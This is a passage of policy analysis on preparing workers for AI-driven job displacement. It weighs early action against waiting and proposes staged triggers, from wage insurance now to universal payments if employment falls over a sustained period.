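Critics of early action can point out that the job market as a whole looks healthy. Experts interviewed for Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) thought AI's biggest effect might be to change workers' tasks rather than cause mass unemployment. A government that acts now may train people for occupations that AI automates next, or slow technology that would have made everyone richer. Slower adoption does give workers more time to adjust. Cameron describes a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on jobs manageable. But everyone also waits longer for the benefits.

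The difficulty of identifying why a job was lost affects aid as well as reporting. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped workers only if an investigator decided that trade had caused their job loss, and some investigators were stricter than others. Deciding whether AI caused a job loss is harder than deciding whether imports did. Helping anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would be fairer and simpler.

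*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty doesn't justify withholding policies that can help workers today. This is persuasive for wage insurance and good training, which also help people displaced by a recession or a factory closure. These policies don't charge firms for adopting AI, and they can recover their costs within a few years, so their value depends little on the risk of a catastrophe. The argument is much weaker for a new tax system or a permanent payment to every adult.

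Governments can decide in advance what conditions would trigger larger measures. Goldman Sachs expects both hiring and firing to stay low through 2027 and AI to have a larger effect in later years, according to Cameron. That leaves time to pass laws that take effect only if the data worsen. The thresholds below are judgements, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Measure | When to start |
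|---|---|
| Survey questions on hiring, age and AI use | Now |
| Wage insurance for anyone who loses a job | Now |
| Industry-based training, apprenticeships and residencies, with control groups | Now, expanding those that work |
| Longer unemployment benefits | When average unemployment over three months is 0.5 points above its low for the past year |
| Large hiring subsidies or public jobs for beginners | When the share of people aged 22 to 27 in work falls 3 points relative to people aged 35 to 44, for a year |
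| Universal payments and new taxes to fund them | When the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work falls 2 points and stays down for two years while the economy grows |

If November's 4.0 per cent is the low point for unemployment, benefits would lengthen when the rate reached 4.5 per cent, with roughly 860,000 more people out of work. An ordinary recession could cause that rise, but people would need the money just as much. The trigger for beginners should use national survey data covering all employers, and the Labor Department should first check that the cause isn't more young people staying in education. The last trigger requires economic growth because a fall in employment during a recession may reverse without a permanent new programme.

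Layoffs that companies blame on AI would be a poor trigger for a programme because the monthly count is erratic. It jumped from a very low figure in October 2026 to about 21,000 in November, which could have triggered a programme within a month.
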